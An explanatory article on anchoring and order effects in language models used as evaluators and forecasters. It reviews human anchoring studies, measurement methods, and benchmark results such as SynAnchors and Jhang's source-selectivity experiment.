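# Anchoring and order effects in AI systems used as evaluators and forecasters

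## What are anchoring and order effects, and how are they measured?

Anchoring is the shift of a judgment toward a number seen beforehand. An order effect is any change in a judgment caused by the order in which items or evidence appear. Psychologists have studied both in people for decades. Language models now grade essays, compare answers and forecast events, so the same questions apply to them.

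The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

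Researchers usually measure such a gap with the anchoring index, which is the difference between the estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel of fortune it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or 0.36. The index is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if people simply copy it. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) also found anchoring in language models, with a median shift of about 7 percentage points in six small, older models. That figure isn't directly comparable with Tversky and Kahneman's 20 points, because it pools many questions and theirs comes from one.

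Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the index in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), along with a method for choosing the anchors. A calibration group first estimates each quantity without an anchor, and the 15th and 85th percentiles of their answers become the low and high anchors for the other participants. This makes the anchors comparably extreme across questions. One of their questions, described in *What have I just done?*, was whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 70 miles, or than 2,000 miles. The median estimate was 300 miles after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one, which gives an index of 1,200/1,930, or 0.62. The calibration group's median was 800 miles, so the low anchor moved the estimate down by 500 miles and the high anchor moved it up by 700.

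### Kinds of anchor and kinds of order effect

An anchor is irrelevant if it carries no information about the answer, like a slot-machine result that someone pastes above an essay before a model grades it. It is informative if it provides some evidence about the answer, like a market price of 62% that a forecaster sees before giving a probability for the same event. The index measures only how far a judgment moved, whichever kind of anchor moved it, so a large value can reflect either a mistake or a sensible use of evidence. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. In the Mississippi question, for example, a person with no idea of the river's length might reasonably suppose that 2,000 miles was not chosen arbitrarily.

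An order effect is called assimilation when a score shifts toward an earlier value, and contrast when it shifts away. If an essay deserves a 7 and the one before it got a 9, assimilation could raise its score to 8, while contrast could lower it to 6 because the essay looks weak by comparison.

Position bias is a preference for an option because of its place in the prompt, as when a judge picks whichever of two answers comes first. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that this matters when such judges rank systems, grade students or filter content. A serial effect is the influence of a judge's earlier ratings on its next one within a batch. For example, a judge might rate a grant proposal lower because the judge has just accepted another. A similar effect occurs in forecasting when the same two news reports lead to different probabilities depending on their order.

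### How a model arrives at a grade or a forecast

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, which is called its context. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The context includes the instructions, any documents and everything the model has already written.

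A model's own output therefore becomes its input. Once it has written "Essay 1: 9/10", it computes the second grade with that 9 in its context, just as it would with a number in the instructions. People also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from the result.

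Something similar can happen within a single answer. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. A rough first guess in that reasoning is still in the context when the model produces its final number.

Token probabilities let researchers detect shifts too small to change the printed answer. Suppose a model grading on a ten-point scale gives the token "7" a probability of 0.50, "8" a probability of 0.30 and "6" a probability of 0.20, for an expected grade of 7.1. If adding an irrelevant 9 to the prompt changes these probabilities to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the most likely grade is still 7, but the expected grade rises to 7.25.

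An AI judge is a language model that scores, classifies or compares pieces of work. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) lists candidate responses, model versions and grant proposals among the things people now use AI judges to evaluate. Users often send many items in one batch, which avoids repeating the instructions and lets the judge compare the items with each other. But the judge then has all its earlier ratings in context when it rates later items.

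An AI forecaster is a language model, or a system built on one, that gives probabilities for future events. The standard measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

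An anchor can improve a forecaster's Brier score even as it raises the anchoring index. A forecaster who would answer 80% unaided might see a market price of 60% and settle on 70%, halfway to the price. If such events happen 60% of the time, the shift improves the forecaster's average Brier score from 0.28 to 0.25. If the anchor were a random number instead of a market price, the same shift would improve the score only by luck.

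### Measuring the pull of a number

Plain differences work well for percentages. They work less well for quantities such as populations or distances, where people and models tend to err by a factor and a few huge estimates can swamp the rest. For these Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses a logarithmic version of the index:

ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor / low anchor)

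Jhang sets the anchors at the true value times 1.5 and divided by 1.5. If the true value is 200, the anchors are 300 and 133.3. Suppose a model answers 230 after the high anchor and 190 after the low one. The index is ln(230/190) / ln(300/133.3) = 0.191/0.811, or about 0.24.

The plain index is also 0.24 here because the anchors are fairly close together. With anchors of 10 and 1,000 and estimates of 50 and 200, the plain index is 0.15 and the logarithmic index is 0.30. Figures from studies that use different versions of the index therefore can't be compared directly.

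Jhang also presents every number under two labels, once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as coming from a "reliable reference source". Source selectivity is the index for the reference source minus the index for the generator. A model with an index of 0.40 for the reference source and 0.10 for the generator has a selectivity of 0.30, meaning that it follows a number more when the prompt describes its source as reliable. Selectivity does not measure accuracy. Both anchors are wrong by a factor of 1.5, and Jhang points out that a model that knows the exact answer may reasonably ignore both.

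Models have a practical advantage over people as subjects because a researcher can ask a model the same question afresh under each anchor. Jhang did this by putting each anchor into a separate call that shared no context with the other, which makes it possible to compute an index for every question. A person who has answered under one anchor can't answer afresh under another, so the human index normally compares groups. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analyzed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and concluded that scores of how susceptible a particular person is are unreliable.

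Another measure, total variation distance, compares whole distributions of answers. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's probabilities in the two distributions. In the grading example above, the differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, so the distance is 0.10, which means a tenth of the probability has moved from some grades to others. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

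The distance does not measure direction. If probability moves from 7 equally to 6 and 8, the distance grows but the expected grade stays the same. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) therefore compute both the distance and the shift in the expected value. They turned estimation questions into multiple choice with nine numerical options. For a question whose true answer is 27 days, the prompt opened with a sentence about a slot machine that contained either 15 or 49. The control prompt replaced the number with a string of X's of the same token length, to separate the effect of the number from that of the extra sentence. They then read the probabilities of the answer letters directly from the model. If they had instead estimated each distribution from a handful of sampled answers, the two would have differed somewhat by chance even if the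 anchor had no effect.

### Measuring the effect of order

Owusu and colleagues also averaged each result over 20 random arrangements of the options, because models can favour a letter or position regardless of the option's content. The simplest check for pairwise judgments is the swap test. The researcher presents answer A before answer B, then reverses the order in a fresh context and checks whether the same answer wins.

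Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. In 80 pairs it picks the same answer both times, in 14 it picks whichever answer comes first, and in 6 it picks whichever comes second. Its consistency rate is 80%. It chose the first position in 108 of its 200 decisions, or 54%, which looks like a small bias. Both figures are necessary because a judge that flips often, but equally in both directions, would have a first-position share of exactly 50%.

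A judge that picks tokens at random may contradict itself even when the order stays the same, so any flip rate should be compared with a baseline from repeated runs in one order. Flip rates from different sets of answers are also hard to compare, because verdicts flip more easily when two answers are close in quality than when one is clearly better.

Li and Ding distinguish validity, which is whether a judge's criterion tracks the quality that people care about, from measurement, which is whether the procedure recovers what the judge concluded by its own criterion. A swap test checks only measurement, so a judge could pass every swap and still prefer longer answers for no good reason.

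Serial effects need more careful measurement because a trend in the items themselves can look like the influence of earlier verdicts. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how accumulated messages affect a model's judgments, included a sequence that ran from clearly good items through ambiguous ones to clearly bad ones. The probability of a "no" rose from 0.07 at the third position to 1.0 by the fourteenth. Earlier verdicts may have influenced later ones, but the clearly bad items began at the fourteenth position, so the probability might have risen anyway. The study detected no significant drift when the items were in a balanced order.

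Researchers usually measure order effects by shuffling the items. Li and Ding had models accept or reject 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. Part of this 6.4-point gap may come from arithmetic rather than a contrast effect, because a proposal can't follow itself. A judge that accepted the same 20 proposals every time would, on average, accept 65.5% of proposals after an acceptance (19 of the other 29) and 69.0% after a rejection (20 of the other 29).

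To separate the two, Li and Ding fit a statistical model in which the log-odds of acceptance depend on the proposal's quality, the rating just before it, whether the proposal comes first in its batch, and how strict the judge is in that batch. The coefficient on the preceding rating measures the serial effect. A positive coefficient means assimilation, and a negative one means contrast. For this judge, the coefficient stayed negative.

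### How well the human findings replicate

Anchoring has largely held up when other laboratories repeated the experiments, unlike many famous results in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. They report the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation. A value of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The effect was 2.42 for the number of babies born per day in the United States, 2.23 for the height of Mount Everest, 1.79 for the population of Chicago and 1.17 for the distance from San Francisco to New York. All four effects were statistically significant in every sample.

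Those figures should be discounted somewhat as evidence of bias, because Klein and colleagues dropped the higher-or-lower question and told participants which side of the anchor the truth was on. That statement makes the anchor informative, so people should use it. The original value of 0.93 that appears beside the figures is an average correlation across 15 questions in a differently designed experiment. It is on a different scale, so the comparison doesn't show that anchoring has grown since 1995.

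*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, provides the broadest evidence. It reports an average effect of 0.825 in Hedges' g, a measure similar to Cohen's d, with a 95% interval from 0.765 to 0.884. The effect remains large after corrections for extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. But results vary between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular case. Effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, measured something other than the quantity in question, or was merely present in the surroundings.

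Comparisons between studies can mislead because studies that use different anchors also differ in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied the conditions experimentally, with 1,968 participants and a preregistered plan. Extreme anchors and mental load strengthened the effect. Less informative anchors weakened it, and people who felt they knew more about the topic shifted their estimates less. Incentives made little or no difference, much as Tversky and Kahneman had found with payoffs.

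Anchoring by numbers that people merely happen to see has replicated much less well. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that these incidental anchors shift judgments. In one example, people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. *Many Labs 2* (2018), which had 15,305 participants and ran each of its 28 replications in about half of its samples, repeated one of these experiments. FORRT's replication atlas, in its entry *Incidental environmental anchors*, gives the resulting effect as d = 0.04, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.09, compared with 0.30 in the original. In *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?*, Shanks and colleagues (2020) ran three further studies and again found no significant incidental effect. They did find robust anchoring with the standard procedure, in which people compare the anchor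 with the answer and then estimate. They suggest that the effect requires explicit thought about the anchor.

An earlier meta-analysis estimated the effect of incidental numbers, which people do not have to think about, at 0.40 even after correcting for publication bias. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* recoded the studies using the test each had based its claim on, and found an effect close to zero. It also concludes that there is no support for the idea that irrelevant numbers bias judgments at all, which goes beyond its data. An irrelevant number carries no information, but people may still have to think about it, as with the wheel of fortune.

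The evidence that irrelevant anchors, in that stricter sense, affect people is mixed. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a price they could see was randomly drawn, then asked for the lowest price they would accept. The random price had no detectable effect on their answers, even though they had to consider it.

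## Do arbitrary numbers shift the estimates of language models?

Arbitrary numbers clearly shifted the estimates of many older and smaller language models. On factual questions, the effect has almost disappeared in some of the strongest current models, but this seems to be partly because they can now recall the answers. When a model has no answer to recall, a supplied number can still move its estimate.

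### Early experiments

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, added hints to questions for GPT models and found that anchoring was common. The stronger models also showed the effect.

Some of Lou and Sun's hints were facts or expert opinions. An expert's figure is an informative anchor, so a model that doesn't know the answer should move toward it. The experiment shows that the hints shifted the models' estimates, but not how much of that shift was a mistake.

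Software estimation is a more practical example. In a 2010 experiment, Magne Jørgensen and colleagues asked some IT developers how much they could finish in a short period, such as a week, and then how much work would remain. They asked others how much work the next delivery would take. The first group's median estimate of the total was 85 hours, and the second group's was 220. The short period may have acted as a low anchor for the first group.

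*Bedre KI-modeller gir ikke automatisk bedre vurderinger* (Jørgensen, 2026), a column in the Norwegian *Computerworld*, describes a 2025 replication that used GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 in place of the developers. The models estimated real tasks from project logs and showed the same kind of anchoring. Jørgensen finds this unsurprising, since a model has little information about how long an unfamiliar task will take and the prompt contains only one number. The two questions also differ in wording, which may explain some of the gap.

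*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) compared models in a pricing scenario and concluded that anchoring depends on the model and is not universal. But a single scenario can't show that a model resists anchors in general.

### The SynAnchors benchmark

Comparing models requires many questions and the same procedure for each model. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions built for this purpose. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated candidate questions from a few examples written by people, and human reviewers then filtered them and looked up the true values. The researchers wanted questions that common models could not already answer, and ran tests to check this.

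The questions come in two formats. In the 60 "semantic" questions, the model first compares the quantity with the anchor and then estimates it. For example, it is asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many fjords Norway has. The comparison is still in the model's context when it gives the estimate. This is close to the procedure Jacowitz and Kahneman used with people and has the same ambiguity, because a model might reasonably treat 2,500 as a clue.

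Each of the 40 "numerical" questions follows an unrelated sentence. In one prompt, the sentence is that a slot machine stopped on 114, and the question is how much a pelican weighs in kilograms. These anchors are irrelevant, so any systematic shift toward them is an error.

Huang and colleagues generally asked each semantic question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. They discarded the highest and lowest 15% of the answers and computed the anchoring index from the medians. A question counted as showing anchoring if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4, a threshold they chose because human studies typically find values of about 0.4 to 0.6.

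For the numerical questions they compared 100 pairs of answers, one with the slot-machine sentence and one without. A question counted if the difference was significant and the answers differed by more than 20% on average. The results for all eleven models were:

| Model | Mean index, semantic format | Semantic questions with anchoring | Numerical questions with anchoring | All questions with anchoring |
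|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.590 | 58.6% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.389 | 38.5% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
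| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

In the numerical format, the slot machine affected answers to more than 60% of the questions in the two smallest models, but 15% or fewer in GPT-4o and the two reasoning models. The decline is weaker in the semantic format. Even DeepSeek-R1 showed anchoring on 32% of the semantic questions (19 of 60), against 15% of the numerical ones (6 of 40). Larger models seem to have improved more at ignoring the slot machine's number than at ignoring a number that the question asks them to consider.

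Huang and colleagues' comparison only modestly supports their conclusion that reasoning offers some protection against anchoring. The percentages correspond to 27 of 99 questions for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, and 25 of 100 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o on the numerical questions. Qwen3 had the lowest total, but Huang and colleagues ran its semantic questions only 30 times each because of cost, and a smaller sample makes it harder for a difference to reach significance. The reasoning models were also much larger than most of the others.

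Some separate evidence suggests that reasoning reduces anchoring. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations in which they told the selling model to use anchoring. The models were susceptible to the tactic, and reasoning models were less so. However, an opening price is evidence of what a seller hopes to get, so a buyer who takes it into account is not necessarily making a mistake.

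### How far to trust the benchmark's figures

The results for the smallest models are less reliable than they appear because Huang and colleagues excluded any question for which they could extract fewer than 30 usable answers. The published percentages are consistent with each other only if this exclusion left 2 of the 60 semantic questions for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 26 for Falcon3-7B. The 50% in the first row of the table is therefore one question out of two.

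Huang and colleagues averaged the absolute value of the semantic index across questions, because a few questions produced shifts away from the anchor that would have canceled some of the shifts toward it. As a result, a model with no anchoring would still get a positive average from chance differences. If half of its questions gave an index of 0.1 and the other half −0.1, the reported mean would be 0.1 instead of 0.

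The measure for the numerical questions has a similar weakness, because it ignores the direction of a change. Suppose a model answers 6 or 12 with equal probability, with or without the slot-machine sentence. On average, half of the pairs will match, a quarter will go from 6 to 12 (a change of 100%) and a quarter from 12 to 6 (a change of 50%). The average change is 37.5%, which is above the 20% threshold even though the sentence has no effect.

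The significance test should catch most such cases. But a model with erratic answers needs only a slight real shift to pass both tests, while a model with steady answers needs a shift of at least 20%. Small models tend to be more erratic, so the measure probably exaggerates the difference between small and large models somewhat. The baseline prompt also had no extra sentence, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the number from that of the sentence. Owusu and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the number with X's.

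*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) compares estimates made with and without an anchor on an 11-point percentage scale. If the points are ten percentage points apart, a shift from 52% to 54% would not show up, because both round to 50%.

Such choices add up. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) set out to demonstrate how much freedom a researcher has when testing a model for anchoring. Its design combined:

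- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- five estimation questions
- three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive or nothing)
- three distances between the anchor and the answer
- three ways of presenting the anchor (as a comparison, embedded in the question or incidental)
- two rules for outliers

That makes 2,430 combinations, or 54 for each model and question. Someone who tries several and reports only one could easily mislead readers. Two careful studies of the same model may also disagree simply because they used different combinations.

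### Current models on factual questions

More recent work separates kinds of anchor more carefully. According to Jhang, the benchmark *AnchorBench* (Borjigin et al., 2026) distinguishes plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and places them in different parts of the prompt. Jhang's own experiment keeps the number the same and changes only its stated source.

Jhang published the plan, including the hypotheses and the rules for dropping tests, on October 22, 2026, before the main data collection. The anchoring experiment used 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new. Each model answered every question once without an anchor and four times with one. The anchors were the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5, each presented once as random and once as reliable. When an anchor was presented as random, the prompt also asked whether the answer was higher or lower. The models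 had no tools or web search.

Qwen3-8B, a small model that ran with its reasoning turned off, had an average index of 0.946 for the random numbers. The index uses a logarithmic scale and the high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so the typical estimate after the high anchor was about 2.15 times the estimate after the low one. The model was nearly copying the anchors, even though the prompt described them as random.

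The index for gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model, was 0.039, which corresponds to a difference of about 3% between the two estimates. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. The models did not respond uniformly to the difference between the random source and the reliable one.

The models differ in size, reasoning, training and the software around them, so the whole gap between Qwen3-8B and the others can't be attributed to size or reasoning. The index of 0.946 also isn't comparable with the SynAnchors figures for small models, which are mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Jhang's anchors are close to the truth, so a model can repeat one and still give a believable answer, while many of the SynAnchors anchors may have been less believable. Huang and colleagues also used the plain index.

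### Why Jhang dropped some of the tests

Jhang had planned to test whether each model's index for random numbers was above zero, and treated 0.10 as the smallest effect that would matter. An index of 0.10 means the estimate after the high anchor is about 8% higher than the estimate after the low one.

Before the main experiment, the models answered ten development questions. The plan included a check for models that already knew the true values, which flagged GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash at both its low and high reasoning settings. Jhang then dropped the planned anchoring tests for these models and reported their results only descriptively.

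A model that remembers the answer isn't really estimating. Someone who remembers that Mount Everest is 8,849 meters high will give that figure whatever number a random generator produces. Their anchoring index will be 0 even if they are easily swayed on questions they can't answer from memory. A test on known facts therefore can't distinguish resistance to anchors from knowledge of the answers.

The test found no significant effect in Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b, though Jhang warns that this doesn't prove the effect is absent. Qwen3-8B served only as a descriptive benchmark and had no planned tests, but its index was so close to 1 that a test was hardly necessary.

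Huang and colleagues chose the SynAnchors questions partly because models did not know the answers. Six of Jhang's ten development questions came from that set, and about a year and a half after its publication, three of the six model configurations knew enough of the answers to trigger the check. These models probably had better general knowledge than the earlier ones, but some may also have seen the questions during training, because the dataset has been public since 2025.

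### A sentencing test without a right answer

Asking for a judgment that has no answer to look up avoids this problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) adapted an experiment on criminal sentencing to Jev, a model that returns choices, scores and probabilities to other software instead of writing text. In the original experiment (Englich and colleagues, 2006), legal professionals threw dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who threw a 3 gave an average sentence of 5.28 months, and those who threw a 9 gave an average of 7.81 months.

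Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev that two dice had been tossed, gave their sum, and then presented the same shoplifting case each time. Jev rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. The researchers collected 500 responses for each sum from 2 to 12 and computed the average sentence implied by the probabilities Jev gave to the points on the scale.

Jev's implied sentence was 6.25 months after a dice sum of 3 and 6.55 months after a 9. The shift was toward the anchor, as in people, but was only 0.30 months (about nine days), compared with 2.53 months for the legal professionals. Dividing each shift by the six-point difference between the dice sums gives an anchoring index of 0.05 for Jev and 0.42 for the legal professionals. Between the lowest sum (2) and the highest (12), Jev's implied sentence rose from 6.34 to 6.81 months, or by about two weeks.

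The implied sentence fell as the dice sum went from 2 to 4, and generally increased from 5 onward. Comparing only a 2 with a 3 would have shown a small shift away from the anchor. The 95% interval for the difference between a 3 and a 9 is narrow, from 0.287 to 0.318 months, but it reflects 500 repetitions of the same prompts. It doesn't show how the effect would vary with a different crime or different wording about the dice.

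Jev's confidence in its answers was also very low. The software reports a confidence score that is 100% when all the probability is on one point of the scale, and 0% when the probability is at least as spread out as it would be if every point were equally likely. The average score never exceeded 17.6%, and it was 0.8% when the dice summed to 12. Yet the dice shifted Jev's answers only slightly, so low confidence alone evidently doesn't make a model copy whatever number is in its prompt. The effect may have been small partly because the dice sum was not a number of months and the prompt never asked Jev to compare it with the sentence.

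A shift of nine days is small for one defendant, but it would matter more in a system that ranks thousands of cases or applies a cutoff, where a small change in a score can reverse a decision. A cutoff of 6.5 months, for instance, would separate the average result after a 3 from the average result after a 9.

### What tests with known answers leave out

Arbitrary numbers shift the factual estimates of newer language models less than those of older ones. Lou and Sun found persistent anchoring even in the stronger GPT models of their time, GPT-4o showed it on about a quarter of the SynAnchors questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had only small anchoring indices in Jhang's experiment. These results are reassuring for people who ask current models for facts, but they are weaker evidence about grading, forecasting or cost estimation, where there is usually no stored answer.

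*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b had a median index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. The same model can therefore appear unaffected by arbitrary numbers or completely swayed by them, depending on the question. However, using the only number available may be a sensible way to answer a question about an invented quantity.

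Familiar questions can overstate a model's ability in another way. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a classic problem that tests whether it notices that a person can't be more likely to both have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job. Jev was right in all 500 responses, but it was wrong in all 500 on an adapted version with the same logic. In a follow-up with 30 such problems and 15,000 responses, it broke the rule 54% of the time. This isn't an anchoring result, but many anchoring tests also use well-known questions and procedures, so a good score on them may not carry over to new material.

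A model's answer can also stay the same while the probabilities behind it change. In another of the Jev experiments, the model had to decide whether to put more money into an unattractive project. It refused in all 2,000 responses, but in the original version, mentioning money already spent raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7%. Someone who saw only the decisions would have concluded that past spending had no effect. Most of the anchoring studies above likewise record only the number the model outputs.

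Jhang's design could help with the problem of known answers, because each model answers every question without an anchor as well as with one. Researchers could compute the index separately for the questions a model gets right without an anchor and for those it gets wrong. If the index for strong models stayed near 0 on the questions they get wrong, that would be much better evidence that they resist arbitrary numbers. The questions would have to be hard enough for current models to get a fair number of them wrong.

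## Why do models follow supplied numbers, and when is it an error?

A model makes an error when it gives a supplied number more weight than the number deserves as evidence. A figure from a good source deserves some weight, especially when the judge knows little about the question, but a slot-machine result deserves none. Models tend to follow numbers more when they are less certain. This is sensible when the number is informative, but some models also do it with slot-machine results.

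### How much weight a number deserves

A judge's final estimate can be written as a weighted average of its own estimate and the anchor:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × anchor

The weight w is 0 if the judge ignores the anchor and 1 if the judge copies it. If w is the same for a high and a low anchor, the two final estimates differ by w times the distance between the anchors, so the anchoring index equals w.

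The best weight depends on how far off each number tends to be. Let V_own be the average squared error of the judge's own estimates and V_anchor that of numbers from the anchor's source. If the errors are independent and neither number is systematically too high or too low, the average squared error of the combination is (1 − w)² × V_own + w² × V_anchor. This is smallest when

w = V_own ÷ (V_own + V_anchor)

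Suppose a model estimates that a repair will cost $1,000, and a mechanic whose quotes are typically off by $100 says $1,300. If the model's own estimates are typically off by $200, the best weight on the mechanic's quote is 200²/(200² + 100²), or 0.8, and the model should answer $1,240. If its estimates are typically off by only $50, the best weight is 50²/(50² + 100²), or 0.2, so it should move only a quarter as far, to $1,060.

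A judge who knows the answer has a V_own of 0 and should ignore even a reliable source. An irrelevant anchor is like a source with unlimited error, so the judge should give it no weight, however uncertain the judge is. An anchoring index of 0.4 is therefore an error if the number came from a slot machine, but it could be too low if the number was a good mechanic's quote.

The formula also assumes that the judge knows how reliable the source is. In practice, a sensible judge gives a number less weight as it becomes harder to believe. A quote of $50,000 for the same repair, for example, would suggest that the mechanic had misread something.

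### Known and invented quantities

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reports an experiment with gpt-oss-120b that covers both extremes of the formula. The model's index was 0 on known facts and about 1 on invented quantities, and neither result is clearly an error. A model that knows nothing about a quantity has a very large V_own, so it should stay close to any number that might be a clue.

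In 3% to 4% of the answers about invented quantities, the model disregarded an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher. These answers evidently reflected some prior about plausible values, even for things that don't exist.

Telling the model it was in a study of anchoring made no difference on the known facts. On the invented quantities, it raised the index slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01 in the version without an assigned personality. The index was therefore high even when the model wasn't told which effect it was supposed to show.

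*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* suggests that, unlike people with partial knowledge, the model does not move its estimates partway toward an anchor. The experiment can't establish this because it had no questions of intermediate difficulty, and most practical estimates, such as the cost of a project, are of that kind. It also tested anchoring in only one model.

Jhang's comparison of sources comes closer to testing whether models give numbers the right weight. Qwen3-8B clearly erred by nearly copying the random numbers, which left almost no room to give a reliable source more weight.

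### Certainty predicts resistance, and accuracy does not

*Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) tested whether a model's certainty predicts how far an irrelevant number will move its answer. It used three versions each of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The base version was trained only to predict text, the instruction-tuned version was further trained to follow requests, and the distilled version had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

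The 50 questions came from a public collection of human anchoring experiments. One asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. It appeared either alone or after a sentence saying that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or 79. Owusu and Feldman computed the probability of each of nine candidate answers from 64 to 79, and used the total variation distance to measure how much the sentence changed these probabilities.

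They measured certainty and accuracy using the model's answers without the slot machine. Certainty was the probability of the model's most likely answer, and accuracy was how far its expected answer was from the truth. They then estimated how each was related to the total variation distance across 600 observations (six models, 50 questions and two anchors).

A one-standard-deviation increase in certainty was associated with a 0.037 decrease in the distance, meaning that about 4 percentage points less probability moved. Accuracy made no detectable difference after controlling for certainty. The slot machine influenced confidently wrong models about as little as confidently right ones. The main results also held in a larger set of 99 questions.

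This partly fits the weighted average. A judge doesn't know how wrong its own estimate is, so it has to set the weight by how uncertain it is about that estimate. Someone who is sure that Gandhi died at 70 has the same reason to discount another person's guess as someone who is sure of the correct answer, 78.

But the slot machine's number carries no information about Gandhi, so a model should give it no weight, however uncertain the model is. The models behaved somewhat as if the number were evidence. This may be because a number placed just before a question in ordinary text is usually relevant to the question. A habit of using such numbers could be useful on average and still produce errors whenever the prompt makes clear that the number is irrelevant.

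Certainty could also predict resistance to an anchor for a simpler reason, even if the model neither weighs evidence nor uses its own certainty to decide how far to move. Suppose the sentence containing the anchor doubles the odds of the anchor's value against every other answer. If all nine answers start out equally likely, the anchor's probability rises from 11% to 20%. If another answer starts at 90% and the remaining eight share the rest equally, the anchor's probability rises only from 1.25% to about 2.5%. The increase is about seven times as large in the uncertain model.

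### Differences between versions and between high and low anchors

Certainty predicted the size of the shift better in the models with further training. A one-standard-deviation increase in certainty went with a shift about 0.08 smaller in the instruction-tuned models and 0.07 smaller in the distilled ones. When Owusu and Feldman pooled the two base models, certainty had almost no relationship with the size of the shift. The difference may come partly from pooling, because the two base models express confidence on different scales. Within the Llama base model alone, the relationship was as strong as in the instruction-tuned Llama.

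High anchors moved more probability than low ones in all six models, and the difference was statistically significant in four. The weighted average does not explain this unless the models treat large values as more credible than small ones.

Overall, 82.5% of the shifts were toward the anchor. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the figure was 86% for high anchors but only 50% for low anchors, the rate expected by chance. The low anchors seem to have changed this model's answers without consistently lowering them. As in SynAnchors, the control prompt had no extra sentence, so part of the shift may come from the added sentence rather than the number in it.

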